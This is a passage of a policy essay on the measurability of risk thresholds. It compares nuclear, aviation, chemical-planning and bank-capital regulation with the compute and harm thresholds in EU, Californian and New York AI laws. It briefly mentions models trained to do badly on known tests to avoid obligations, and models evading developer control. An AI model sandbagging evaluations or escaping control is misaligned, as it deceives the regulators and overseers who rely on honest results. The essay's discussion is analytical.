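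In March 1979, about six months after the review, part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The country's largest reactors had run for only a few hundred reactor-years. If the chance of a melt was one in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of a melt within 300 reactor-years was about 1.5%. If it was one in 4,000, the chance was still only about 7%. The accident therefore suggested that the study's figure was too low for the reactors then running, but one event wasn't enough to be sure.

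### From an estimate to a goal

Regulators who have an estimate of risk must still decide how much risk is acceptable. Two months after Three Mile Island, the NRC's independent Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards urged the agency to set numerical goals. The committee admitted that engineers would often have to rely mainly on judgement, but thought numbers could serve as yardsticks for it.

NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* describes the committee's first attempt at safety goals, in 1980. For each kind of risk, the committee proposed a goal and a higher limit beyond which the risk was unacceptable. Its goal for a large-scale melt was one in 10,000 per reactor-year. It doubted that anyone could show with much confidence that the chance was far below this, because sabotage and earthquakes were hard to account for. It added a separate limit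 on how often a melt should lead to a large release of radioactivity, instead of asking for a smaller number.

The NRC included the figure of one in 10,000 in its 1983 trial goals, but told its staff not to use any of the goals for licensing. It dropped the figure from its final policy in 1986. In that policy, the NRC said nuclear power should add no significant risk to people's lives, and used two numbers to judge this. For people living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents. The same percentage applied to cancer deaths among people within ten miles. Later guidance gives the first number as about one chance in two million per year.

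In 1990 the NRC revived the figure of one in 10,000, this time for the chance of core damage, as "a very useful subsidiary benchmark" for judging its rules on preventing accidents. In the same decision, it said that the plants it had sampled appeared to do better than the health goals required, but that the calculations were still too uncertain to serve as licensing standards. Its staff were to use the goals to judge whether the regulations as a whole made reactors safe enough. Individual plants still had to comply with the regulations themselves, and inspectors could check whether they did.

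The NRC's 1986 policy also proposed that a "large release" of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, but it didn't define "large". In 1990 the commissioners approved a definition, suggested by the staff, that included the words "an amount, to be determined by the staff". When the staff tried to fill in the amount, they found that combining that frequency with any large release would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals it was supposed to represent. The NRC gave up in 1993. Meanwhile, General Electric didn't try to define "large" but declared that a new reactor design met the goal because the dose it had used was much less than "large".

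The figure for core damage stayed in use and became somewhat stricter. By 1997 the NRC's staff wanted plants with a calculated core damage frequency above one in 10,000 to propose only licence changes that would lower the frequency or leave it unchanged. This is still less strict than a pass mark, since a plant with a calculated frequency of 1.1 in 10,000 doesn't have to close.

### One in a billion flight hours

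Aviation regulators started from accidents that had actually happened. The record showed about one serious accident per million flight hours, and about a tenth of these came from failures in the aircraft's systems. That makes one per ten million hours, and regulators wanted new designs to do no worse. They then assumed that an airliner has about 100 conditions in which a failure could be catastrophic, and divided the allowance equally among them:

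1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

Each such condition is therefore allowed to occur about once in a billion flight hours. The first two factors came from experience, but the 100 was an assumed round number. If an aircraft had 300 such conditions, each just meeting the limit, its systems would cause three times as many accidents as regulators intended to allow.

No test can confirm that one condition meets the limit. Under Mantel and Bryan's rule, engineers would need 4.6 billion flight hours without a failure to be 99% sure. That would take one aircraft about 525,000 years of flying day and night, or a thousand aircraft 525 years, and engineers would have to start again if they changed the design significantly.

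For hardware, engineers can avoid testing the whole system by measuring the failure rates of individual parts and combining them in a fault tree. Ricky Butler and George Finelli, two NASA researchers, argued in 1993 that this doesn't work for software. Three computers running the same program will all produce the same error. An aircraft manufacturer could have separate teams write three different programs, but the teams might find the same parts difficult and make mistakes in the same places. Testers would need about as many hours to show that the programs fail independently enough as they would to test the whole system.

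The reliability researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year by asking what a reasonable person should believe after a successful test. Suppose that she starts with no view about the failure rate, treating all rates as equally likely, and then sees the software run for s hours without failing. The chance that it will run for another t hours is

s / (s + t)

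After 10,000 hours, or about 14 months of continuous testing, she should therefore give the software an even chance of surviving another 10,000. The chance that it will survive a billion hours is only about one in 100,000. She could be more confident if she had other strong reasons to trust the software, but then most of her confidence would come from those reasons rather than from the test.

Regulators accepted this limit on what testing can show. They examine how developers wrote and checked the software instead of asking manufacturers to prove a failure rate, and they demand more when a failure would be worse. For the most critical programs, developers must trace the code back to written requirements, test every decision in it thoroughly, and have people other than the programmers check much of the work. These steps catch mistakes, but nobody knows how to convert them into a number of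 failures per billion hours.

### The case for numbers that nobody could verify

Lewis and his fellow reviewers distrusted WASH-1400's probabilities, but they still wanted the NRC to use its methods more. The fault trees had shown that a problem with a check valve, which stops water from flowing backwards, contributed most to the risk of a meltdown in one type of reactor. By 1978 engineers had dealt with the problem in the affected reactors. They could see that this valve was worth fixing first whether the chance of a meltdown was one in 2,000 or one in 200,000.

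A ranking of dangers can still be right when the probabilities have large errors, as long as the errors affect all the dangers in roughly the same way. WASH-1400 ranked small leaks of cooling water and human mistakes among the important causes of accidents, and Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC's research and inspections did not reflect this. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. According to the NRC's policy statement in the Federal Register (1995), both major investigations of the accident recommended wider use of probabilistic analysis.

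A very demanding target can also change a design before anyone tries to verify that the target has been met. No single pump or computer is reliable enough to fail only once in a billion hours, so an aircraft designer aiming for that rate has to provide backups and then look for anything that could disable them all at once. In 1987, the NRC's advisory committee argued more broadly that numerical goals would help regulators and the industry make more consistent decisions, even though nobody could calculate risk precisely and regulators must leave margins for this.

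These benefits depend on knowing a lot about how a system fails. Reactor engineers had drawings of the plant, a list of its parts, and at least some records of how often such parts broke. Individual components of a neural network don't have known failure rates. Lewis and colleagues advised that, where data were inadequate, analysts should still map the possible accidents but state the limits of their knowledge. They added that nobody should press analysts for more than upper or lower bounds on what they could not quantify.

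## What happens when different assessors measure against the same limit?

Two competent teams of engineers may get different answers when they calculate a risk that nobody can observe. European researchers measured how much the answers can differ by having several teams assess the same chemical plant.

### One ammonia plant and seven teams

In the first exercise, from 1988 to 1990, 11 teams analysed the dangers of an ammonia facility. *ASSURANCE* (Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou, 2000) reports that the results differed very widely, but that the organisers could not trace the causes in enough detail. A second exercise, the ASSURANCE project, ran from 1998 to 2001 to find those causes. Its seven teams came from four research institutes, a university, a consultancy and the British safety regulator. They studied a site with a refrigerated tank of 15,000 tonnes, ten smaller pressurised tanks,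 a pipeline, and terminals for ships and trucks. All the teams received the same documents and could question the staff.

Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002) compared the results in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*. Six of the teams had estimated how often certain accidents would happen, and for two of these accidents the highest estimate was more than 10,000 times the lowest. For example, one team expected a particular ten-inch pipe to break once in 2,500 years, and another expected it to break once in 50 million years.

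Much of this gap came from different assumptions about the plant. One team assumed that the pipe was in use for 20 hours a year, while others assumed 8,000 hours or more. The length of pipe they considered ranged from 10 to 900 metres. The organisers then told everyone to assume 10 metres and 8,000 hours, and the estimates for this pipe came within a factor of six of each other. For most of the other accidents, the estimates still differed by a factor of between ten and a hundred after the organisers had fixed such facts.

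The rest came mainly from judgement. Teams took their failure rates from different handbooks, or chose different numbers from the same handbook. They also disagreed about which causes to count. For the arm that connects a truck to the plant, one team's estimate was still 14,000 times the lowest. That team had included the truck moving off by accident and two kinds of faulty connection. It found no failure records for these causes, so it guessed, and the guesses made up most of its estimate. Leaving out these causes would have brought its estimate much closer to the others, but a truck can drive off while still connected.

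Teams also meant different things by the same words. Some took the "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank to mean that the whole tank vanishes and releases its contents at once. Others assumed that the steel tank breaks but the concrete wall around it holds, and one assumed that part of the roof fails. Their estimates of the distance at which the gas would kill about 1% of the people exposed ranged from 250 metres to almost five kilometres. Lauridsen and colleagues rated the definition of the accident as the most important source of uncertainty in the exercise.

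These differences would have affected where people could live. Five teams produced comparable maps of the area where the yearly risk of death was above one in a million. The average radius of this area ranged from 820 to 1,676 metres, so a planner would have had to keep houses off about two square kilometres using one team's map and almost nine using another's. If the areas were circles, a house 1,200 metres away would have been too close according to two teams and acceptable according to the other three.

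Lauridsen and colleagues mention an earlier European exercise on the reliability of technical systems, in which the teams' best estimates differed by much more than each team's own margin of error. A planner who had hired only one team would probably not have guessed how much the others would disagree.

All six teams that calculated probabilities put the bursting of a tanker truck among the least likely accidents. The seventh team ranked accidents by how many independent failures each would require, without considering how likely those failures were, and put the same event among the most likely. The six also agreed that the site broke the Dutch limit on accidents that kill many people at once, after the organisers had invented an unusually dense population nearby. At a frequency of once in 100,000 years, the limit allowed about ten deaths, and the teams' estimates ranged from 20 to 2,000.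 Every estimate was over the limit, so the wide range did not affect the verdict.

### Why the Dutch government chose one method

Dutch law prohibits houses and schools wherever a person's chance of being killed by an accident at a nearby plant is more than one in a million per year. The calculation assumes that this person stands outdoors, unprotected, day and night. A difference of a few metres in the calculated boundary can decide whether someone may build.

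The Netherlands first tried to get consistent results with detailed guidelines. RIVM (2002), the national institute for public health and the environment, reported a test of five sets of calculation tools on an imaginary plant. The participants' results were within about a factor of ten of each other, much closer than in earlier exercises. But every participant had departed from the guidelines somewhere, because of the software, because an instruction was impractical, or because they disagreed with it on principle. RIVM doubted that local officials would notice such departures, and thought further improvement would be difficult unless the guidelines became law.

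In 2006 the government chose a single software package, SAFETI-NL, and in 2008 made it compulsory, along with a manual that fixes most of the inputs. *Rituals in Risk Evaluation for Land-Use Planning*, by van Xanten, Pietersen and colleagues (2013), explains that legislators wanted legal certainty, so that a plant's compliance would not depend on which model or expert it had used. According to RIVM's *Toepassingsgebied, uitgangspunten en beperkingen van het Rekenvoorschrift Omgevingsveiligheid en Safeti-NL* (2026), a note on the method's scope and limits, another aim was to debate the right method once, at national level, instead of at every permit application.

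The plan largely worked. *Evaluation of the Use of the Prescribed Quantitative Risk Assessment Method* (Uijt de Haag, Gooijer and colleagues, 2013) found that calculations had become much more uniform. Officials could rerun a company's calculation on their own computers, and sometimes caught differences between the report and the data the company had entered. But the simpler procedure also attracted inexperienced consultants. By 2010 about 190 organisations had a licence, which required one employee to take a four-day course, although the country needed only around 250 assessments a year.

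### What the agreement concealed

One of the fixed inputs is the chance that a pressurised tank bursts and its contents boil explosively. Van Xanten and colleagues traced it to three studies from 1969 to 1975, mostly of steam vessels. At the end of the 1970s, analysts cut the failure rate from those studies by a factor of at least ten, without a thorough argument. British regulators assume that such explosions happen 40 to 140 times as often as this input implies.

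The assumed failure rate strongly affects where the boundary falls. At a medium-sized filling station for liquefied petroleum gas (LPG), the prescribed method put the one-in-a-million boundary 50 metres from the point where tankers unload. If the chance of an explosion during unloading were 50% higher, the boundary would be at 100 metres, and if it were ten times higher, at 190 metres. Every consultant in the country would still get 50 metres, because they would all use the failure rate in the manual.

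That doesn't show that the Dutch boundaries are too close to the plants, because the prescribed method predicts more severe heat injuries than the alternatives do. For one large explosion, it put the radius within which more than half of those exposed would die at 200 metres, compared with 130 metres using a British formula and 70 using another. The errors may partly cancel out, but the agreement among all the consultants doesn't show by how much.

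Once an input has legal force, it becomes harder to correct, because a better estimate may put existing houses on the wrong side of the boundary. RIVM releases updated versions of the software and manual as knowledge improves about, for example, how poisonous a substance is or how heavy gases spread. The ministry does not make some of these improvements compulsory, at least not immediately, because of the consequences for land use. So an up-to-date version can exist alongside the version that the law requires. In 2013 companies could still apply to use a better model, though they had made only two requests in five years. The current rules allow no other software and no departure from the prescribed inputs.

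Pasman and Fabiano call the Dutch solution "scientifically unsatisfactory" in *Trends, problems and outlook in risk assessments* and fear that it discourages improvement. They are right about the science, but an official still has to tell a family whether it may build a house, and two families in the same position should get the same answer. RIVM considers the method usable for drawing zones uniformly, but not for calculating precisely how much gas or heat would reach a particular building.

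Countries can sometimes get similar results without a common method. *An international comparison of four quantitative risk assessment approaches* (Gooijer, Cornil and Lenoble, 2011) applied British, French, Walloon and Dutch methods to an imaginary LPG plant. The methods differ in how they calculate risk and in which harms they count, yet they gave similar results. INERIS and RIVM's *Benchmark study for a flammable liquid depot* also found considerable similarity between French and Dutch results. One possible reason is that these accidents were relatively well understood. In the Dutch test of five sets of tools, participants' results differed little for accidents that the guidelines covered, and more for those with no established method.

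### Banks that weigh their own risks

Banking regulators had a similar problem, but the assessors had money at stake. A bank needs capital, mostly its shareholders' money, to absorb losses. The standards of the Basel Committee, a group of banking supervisors from many countries, set a bank's minimum capital at 8% of its risk-weighted assets. The bank calculates these by multiplying the value of each asset by a weight that is higher for riskier assets. The committee let banks calculate many of the weights with their own models.

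Suppose that a bank has €60 billion of mortgages, €40 billion of loans to companies, and €4 billion of capital. Its own model gives mortgages a weight of 20% and company loans a weight of 80%. Its risk-weighted assets, in billions, are

60 × 0.2 + 40 × 0.8 = 44

and its capital ratio is 4/44, or 9.1%. Another bank's model would give the same assets weights of 30% and 100%:

60 × 0.3 + 40 × 1.0 = 58

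The ratio is now 4/58, or 6.9%. The bank has the same loans and capital, but it passes with one set of weights and fails with the other.

Real banks hold different assets, so supervisors could not tell from published ratios how much of the variation came from the models. The Basel Committee (2013) therefore gave 15 banks the same imaginary portfolios of shares, bonds and other traded assets. Later that year, the Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) reported a second round, with 17 banks and more complex portfolios. For the two most diversified portfolios, the standard deviation of the capital requirement was between 24% and 30% of the average. If the average was €100 million, requirements of about €75 million and €125 million would both have been fairly typical.

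The committee found that modelling choices caused most of the variation. Banks differed, for instance, in how many years of market history they used. When the committee recalculated one common measure of risk using the same length of history and standardising two other choices, the variation fell by about a third. The rest arose because the banks calculated different figures for what the same portfolio would have gained or lost in the past.

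The committee wanted to narrow the choices, but it did not try to judge which banks were right or how much variation was acceptable. It thought some variety was desirable, because the financial system could become less stable if all banks modelled risk in the same way. A mistake in a model that every bank uses could leave them all short of capital in the same crisis.

### A limit on favourable models

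The revised Basel rules include an output floor. A bank may still use its own models, but its risk-weighted assets can't fall below a set share of what they would be under the standard weights that regulators publish. Suppose the standard weights are 50% for mortgages and 100% for company loans, which gives €70 billion for the bank in the example, and the floor is three-quarters of this, or €52.5 billion. The bank can no longer report €44 billion, so its ratio becomes 4/52.5, or 7.6%, and it no longer meets the requirement. A bank whose model gave €58 billion would be unaffected, so some disagreement remains, but a bank gains much less by using the most favourable model.

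A floor helps only if banks can't influence it. The Basel Committee's second round included some complex securities for which the rules already had a floor, but the banks had calculated that floor with internal models too, and it varied more than any of the other risk measures. National rules can also differ. Grant Thornton, an accounting and consulting firm, compared how jurisdictions had adopted the revised framework and found that national changes had led to material divergence.

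The Dutch method removes nearly all of the assessor's discretion, while the output floor only limits how far a bank can lower the risk it reports. The floor suits banking because banks save money by reporting less risk, and regulators worry much less about a bank that reports too much. It also leaves banks some reason to improve their models, a reason Dutch chemical companies don't have.

Both remedies can be gamed. If every company loan has the same standard weight, a bank has a reason to choose the riskier borrower, who pays more interest. The Dutch manual's fixed failure rates create a similar problem, because excellent maintenance barely lowers a plant's calculated risk. Uijt de Haag and colleagues report that users consider this an important drawback, especially when a company offers extra safety measures to solve a land-use problem. A company near the limit is better off changing something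 that affects the calculation, such as the number of tanker deliveries, even if better maintenance would prevent more accidents. If assessors can choose their own methods, they may still be tempted to look for the one that gives the most favourable answer.

### What carries over to AI testing

Regulators could run the same kind of exercise on an AI model, and in one respect it would be easier, because several teams could test exact copies of the model and report whether it had crossed a given threshold. The ammonia project suggests that the organisers should first check whether the teams agree on what the threshold means. "Meaningful" help to a novice leaves at least as much room for interpretation as the "catastrophic rupture" of a tank. The results would probably be more informative than the margin of error in any one developer's system card.

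The Dutch solution would be harder to copy for AI. The Netherlands took 27 years to get from its first study of such risks, in 1981, to a compulsory method, and AI models change much faster than that. A ministry that hesitates to update a formula for how gas spreads would struggle even more to keep a compulsory AI test current. Developers could also manipulate results more directly than the owner of a chemical tank can, by training a model to do well on a known test, or to do badly if a high score would bring extra obligations.

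Chemical engineers and banks can also check their assumptions against records. Van Xanten and colleagues could criticise the Dutch failure rate partly because newer British data on pressure vessels existed. Bank supervisors can compare a model's predictions with the bank's later profits and losses. Such checks are weakest for the rare disasters that matter most, but they can reveal a bad model before a disaster happens. AI testers have no comparable records for the catastrophes in safety frameworks.

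The Dutch method also leaves out terrorism and sabotage. RIVM explains that their likelihood is hard to estimate and can change from year to year with the geopolitical situation, so it is an unsuitable basis for deciding where to build houses. An AI developer can't leave out deliberate harm, because many capability thresholds are about people who would use a model to make weapons or attack computer systems.

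Uijt de Haag and colleagues recognise that a prescribed method may not fit new technologies. They recommend that analysts first ask whether the substance, process, equipment or scale is new, and then change the method if necessary. For the most advanced AI models, the answer to at least one such question would nearly always be yes.

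## Can the numbers in AI laws be measured?

The Dutch government got consistent risk calculations by prescribing a single method. AI legislators could more easily use training compute, because developers can count the operations themselves. European, Californian and New York law all base their main threshold on it. Developers can measure training compute far better than anyone can measure the pace of AI progress, but compute is a poor guide to whether a model is dangerous.

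### The thresholds at the end of 2026

The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models (models that can do many different tasks) that pose a "systemic risk". The European Commission's official online text of *Article 51* includes models with "high impact capabilities" in this class. Regulators presume that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, report serious incidents and protect the model against hackers. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed other parts of the Act but did not change this number. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers who break the rules, although Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Commission's evaluation unit has only 36 staff.

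California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. Any company that trains a model above that threshold must publish a report when it releases the model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Only companies that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before must publish and follow a safety framework.

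New York's RAISE Act will apply from 1 January 2027. The governor signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it into line with California's law, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. The original version covered a model only if its computing also cost more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

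An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, had a similar cost test. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, developers would have applied it using the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training. A company that trains a model with 10^26 operations on chips that each perform 500 trillion operations a second needs about 56 million hours of chip time. At $2 an hour, this would cost $111 million and the bill would cover the model, but at $1.70 it would cost $94 million and the model would be exempt. A threshold in operations alone avoids this problem, but it will catch cheaper and cheaper models as the price of computing falls.

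### Why lawmakers chose compute

Developers can estimate the number of operations before they start training, because they have to reserve computing power in advance. Lawmakers could have used a test score instead, but nobody can test a model before it is trained. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell developers to estimate the number of operations before the main training run, and to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass 10^25 operations. The guidelines aren't binding on developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

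California's legislators had similar priorities. The state's Department of Technology must advise them every year, starting by January 2027, on whether to update the law's definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, whether this is simple to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute meets the first two criteria well but is harder for outsiders to verify.

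### Counting the operations

A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it, and its training text consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To process one token, the model multiplies by each parameter once and adds up the results, which takes about two operations per parameter. Training then works backwards through the model to find out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more. The total for P parameters and D tokens is therefore roughly

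6 × P × D

A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs

6 × 100 billion × 15 trillion = 9 × 10^24 operations

which is 10% below the European threshold. Developers rarely stop there. They usually go on to reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked, and they may have a model write some of the training text (synthetic data). If this work adds 20%, the total is 1.08 × 10^25, which is over the threshold.

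The classification depends on whether the extra work counts. As a general rule, the Commission says developers should include all computing that contributed to the model's capabilities. It gives examples of what counts and what doesn't, and warns that the list of exclusions may change.

| Use of computing power | Counts towards 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Main training run and later fine-tuning | Yes |
| Writing private synthetic data, including samples that the developer discards | Yes |
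| Writing synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a separate model to grade the main model's answers | No |
| Training a larger model from which the new one learns | No |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No |
| Evaluations and safety tests | No |

Suppose that more than half of the extra 20% went into training a grading model. The developer may leave that part out of the count, which brings the total back below 10^25. If the extra computing went into writing synthetic data instead, the developer could apparently get the same result by publishing the data. Neither choice would make the model less capable.

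The Commission also uses a narrower count for its lower threshold of 10^23, which helps to decide whether a model is general-purpose. For this threshold, developers include only the computing that directly contributed to changing the parameters, so one model can have two correct totals under the same guidelines.

California's law has no comparable list. It counts compute from the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications", but does not mention synthetic data. A company near 10^26 operations would have to decide for itself whether to count the compute used to generate its synthetic training text.

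### Two methods of estimation

The formula works with a model's total parameter count only if the model uses every parameter on every token. Many large models use only a small share at a time. If a model has 600 billion parameters but uses 40 billion on each of 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives 5.4 × 10^25 operations with the total count and 3.6 × 10^24 with the count actually used. The smaller figure is right, because unused parameters add no computation. But an outsider who knew only the model's total size could easily conclude that it had used about five times the European threshold.

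Developers may also estimate training compute from their hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their top speed and the average share of that speed they achieved. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and recalculate them later, which can add about two operations per parameter and token to the usual six. The Commission excludes this repeated work. A developer that forgot to subtract it could report 1.2 × 10^25 operations for a model that should count as 9 × 10^24.

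An example in the guidelines shows how much the last factor, the share of top speed, can matter. The Commission estimated the compute of an image generator that had used 200,000 chip-hours. It assumed that the chips could perform 300 trillion operations a second and had run at 50% of that speed. The total is about 1.08 × 10^23 operations, just above the threshold for general-purpose models. At 40%, the estimate would have been 8.6 × 10^22, just below the threshold.

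The image generator was one of eight models the Commission used to choose that line. The AI Act suggests that a model with a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, is general-purpose, and the Commission wanted an equivalent number of operations. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the consultation draft had proposed 10^22. The Commission raised this tenfold after deciding that some of its original examples, which universities and nonprofits had trained purely for research, were unrepresentative. The largest of the eight models it finally used has 3.8 billion parameters and falls below the line. The smallest, with 600 million, falls above it because its developer trained it on far more text.

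The Commission treats 10^23 training operations as an indication that a model is general-purpose, not as a definition. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10^24 operations. The lower threshold is therefore less exact than it looks, but also less likely to misclassify a model.

### A 30% margin of error

Developers may use any method they believe is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. They must describe the method and give the figure to two significant digits, such as 2.3 × 10^25. With a 30% error, the true number could be from 1.6 × 10^25 to 3.0 × 10^25, so the second digit means very little.

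For the model at 9 × 10^24, the permitted range runs from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25, so the developer could in good faith report a figure below the threshold when the true total was above it. For any reported figure between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25, the true total could be on the other side of the threshold.

The Commission compares the estimate itself with the threshold, with no guard band for error. A developer whose estimate falls below 10^25 need not notify anyone yet, but must keep track of its computing in case the total rises. The Commission could add a guard band by requiring notification from 7.7 × 10^24, so that a model above the threshold would still be reported if its estimate was 30% too low.

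A 30% error in measuring compute probably matters little. If the compute of leading models triples every year, the error amounts to less than three months of growth. A developer that wrongly places one model below the threshold is likely to be well above it with the next. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if it judges the model to be as capable as those above it.

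### When somebody else modifies the model

Companies often take another developer's model and train it further. The Commission treats such a company as the developer of a new model only if it uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. The threshold is relative because training a larger model takes more compute per token.

If a company neither knows nor can estimate the original figure, the Commission replaces it with the relevant legal threshold. For a model that poses a systemic risk, the company's limit is then a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Suppose that a company uses 5 × 10^24 operations to modify a model whose original training took 3 × 10^25, a figure the developer has not disclosed. The company is over its limit and takes on the full duties. If the developer later reveals the figure, the limit rises to 10^25 and the company is under it, even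 though the modified model has not changed.

The vetoed Californian bill set a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning. SB 53 has no separate threshold for fine-tuning. A person counts as a frontier developer only if they themselves used, or intend to use, enough computing power to meet the definition.

### How well can outsiders check?

Many developers do not disclose their training compute, so groups such as Epoch AI estimate it from what is known about a model's size, data or hardware. The errors in these estimates multiply. Suppose an analyst could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 about the number of chips, and by a factor of 1.3 about each of two other inputs, the training time and how busy the chips were. If all three errors go the same way, the result is off by a factor of about 2.5. If the estimate is 2 × 10^25, the true value could then be anywhere from 8 × 10^24 to 5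 × 10^25.

Such an estimate is accurate enough to distinguish a small model from a leading one, but not to settle a dispute near the threshold. Sources even disagree about whether a law covers anyone. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* says that no current model meets the threshold of 10^26, and that the threshold is several orders of magnitude above the current generation. A statement in the California Legislature's analysis of the bill refers to companies that have already trained such models and describes them as spending hundreds of millions of dollars. The Brookings account must be wrong about the size of the gap, because three orders of magnitude below 10^26 is 10^23, which the European Commission considers typical for a model with only a billion parameters.

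Outsiders would also struggle to catch a developer that stopped training just short of a threshold. Economists can detect taxpayers keeping their income just below a cutoff because tax records are exact and show a cluster there. Estimates of training compute that are off by a factor of two would blur any similar cluster of AI models. To find out whether a developer had stopped at 9 × 10^24 operations to avoid the rules, a regulator would need the company's own records, and probably its internal discussions too.

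### How well does compute track danger?

The European Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do. The computer scientist Sara Hooker went further in 2024, arguing that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, since better data and training methods let small models outperform much larger, older ones. A threshold that looks sensible when legislators choose it may soon be at the wrong level.

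Much of a model's ability also depends on computation done after training. A model with 100 billion parameters uses about 2 × 10^14 operations to write an answer of 1,000 tokens. If it first reasons for 50,000 tokens, it uses about fifty times as many, and on hard problems it will often do much better. The European and Californian thresholds exclude this computation because they cover only the operations used to make the model, including the reinforcement learning that teaches it to reason.

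Distillation, in which a small model learns from the answers of a larger one, creates a bigger gap. Suppose a developer uses 2 × 10^26 operations to train a model with 500 billion parameters, then has it write two trillion tokens of training text. Writing takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so this text requires 2 × 10^24 operations. The developer then trains a model with 20 billion parameters on this text and 18 trillion other tokens, which takes another 2.4 × 10^24. The small model may gain much of the larger one's skill, but its total is only 4.4 × 10^24, less than half the European threshold, because the Commission excludes the training of the larger model.

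Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study AI governance, defended compute thresholds in 2024, but only as a first filter. Such a filter has to be easy to apply early, and it can let regulators ignore the great majority of models. Closer tests should then determine which of the remaining models need safeguards. On this view, Hooker's examples show that nobody should use compute to decide how dangerous a model is, but not that it is useless for deciding which models to examine first.

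This defence is persuasive only if the filter's mistakes can be corrected. In the EU, the Commission can add a model that is below the threshold, and a developer can argue that a model above it is not among the most advanced. The developer has to provide evidence, such as benchmark scores, and can't rely on the safeguards it has added. California's threshold is part of the definition of a frontier model, so the state can't apply the law to a dangerous model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations. Its legislators knew this, and wrote in the law that smaller companies' models might one day need further legislation.

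The closer tests are also less developed than the filter. The AI Act calls for regulators to evaluate high-impact capabilities with suitable tools and benchmarks, but an internal Commission note from early 2026 gave low priority to working out the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, adds that the Commission had not yet asked for any technical standards for general-purpose models. Until the Commission specifies such tests, regulators will rely on a threshold meant as a first filter more than its defenders intended.

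### A fixed number and a moving frontier

The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". That standard rises whenever somebody releases a better model, but the threshold of 10^25 operations stays fixed. A model just over the threshold may have been among the best in the world in 2023 and far behind by 2026. The presumption that models above the threshold have high-impact capabilities therefore becomes wrong for more and more models, even if every developer counts its operations perfectly.

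The Commission can change the number without a new law, and it has been under pressure to do so. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to lighten the burden on their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, published in April, Bertuzzi (2026) expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months and noted that the Commission had not committed to an update.

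The governments have partly commercial motives, but they are lobbying openly about where to set the threshold. Quietly leaving a certain kind of synthetic data out of the count could exempt the same companies with much less debate.

Raising the threshold could also exempt dangerous models. If 10^25 operations are enough to make a dangerous model, they will still be enough after the leading companies have moved on to 10^27, and better training methods may make new models trained with 10^25 operations more dangerous than earlier ones. A threshold that rises with the leading models suits a law about the newest and least understood models, but a law about a specific ability, such as helping someone make a weapon, might have to lower its threshold over time.

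### Deaths and dollars

SB 53 also sets numerical thresholds for harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will "materially contribute" to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

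Another California Assembly analysis shows that an earlier draft set the number at 100 people. New York's 2025 version also used 100, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 6953*. California's legislators had no obvious way to prove that 50 was better, but the choice probably made little difference to any company's assessment, because nobody can forecast an AI-assisted attack well enough to say that it would harm 80 people rather than 40.

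The probability is the difficult part to measure, and the law describes it only as "material". Suppose two experts agree that 20 groups a year will try to use a model to make a biological weapon. One thinks that each has a one in 1,000 chance of causing mass deaths with the model's help, and the other thinks one in 100,000. The first expects about a 2% chance of a catastrophe each year and the second about 0.02%. They may have no data to settle the disagreement. Even if they agreed on 0.02%, they could not tell from the law whether that was material, whereas Dutch planners have a numerical limit of one in a million.

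The company must also exclude harm from information that people could find elsewhere in a substantially similar form. It therefore has to estimate the model's uplift, but the law does not specify a method.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish their own thresholds, assess their models against them and summarise the results. It does not require anyone to calculate whether a model has crossed the line of 50 casualties. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the law allows a statement made in good faith if it was reasonable in the circumstances. A court would therefore examine whether the company had been honest and reasonable, rather than whether its forecast was correct. The harm figures mainly determine which kinds of disaster companies write about, and a rough number is enough for that.

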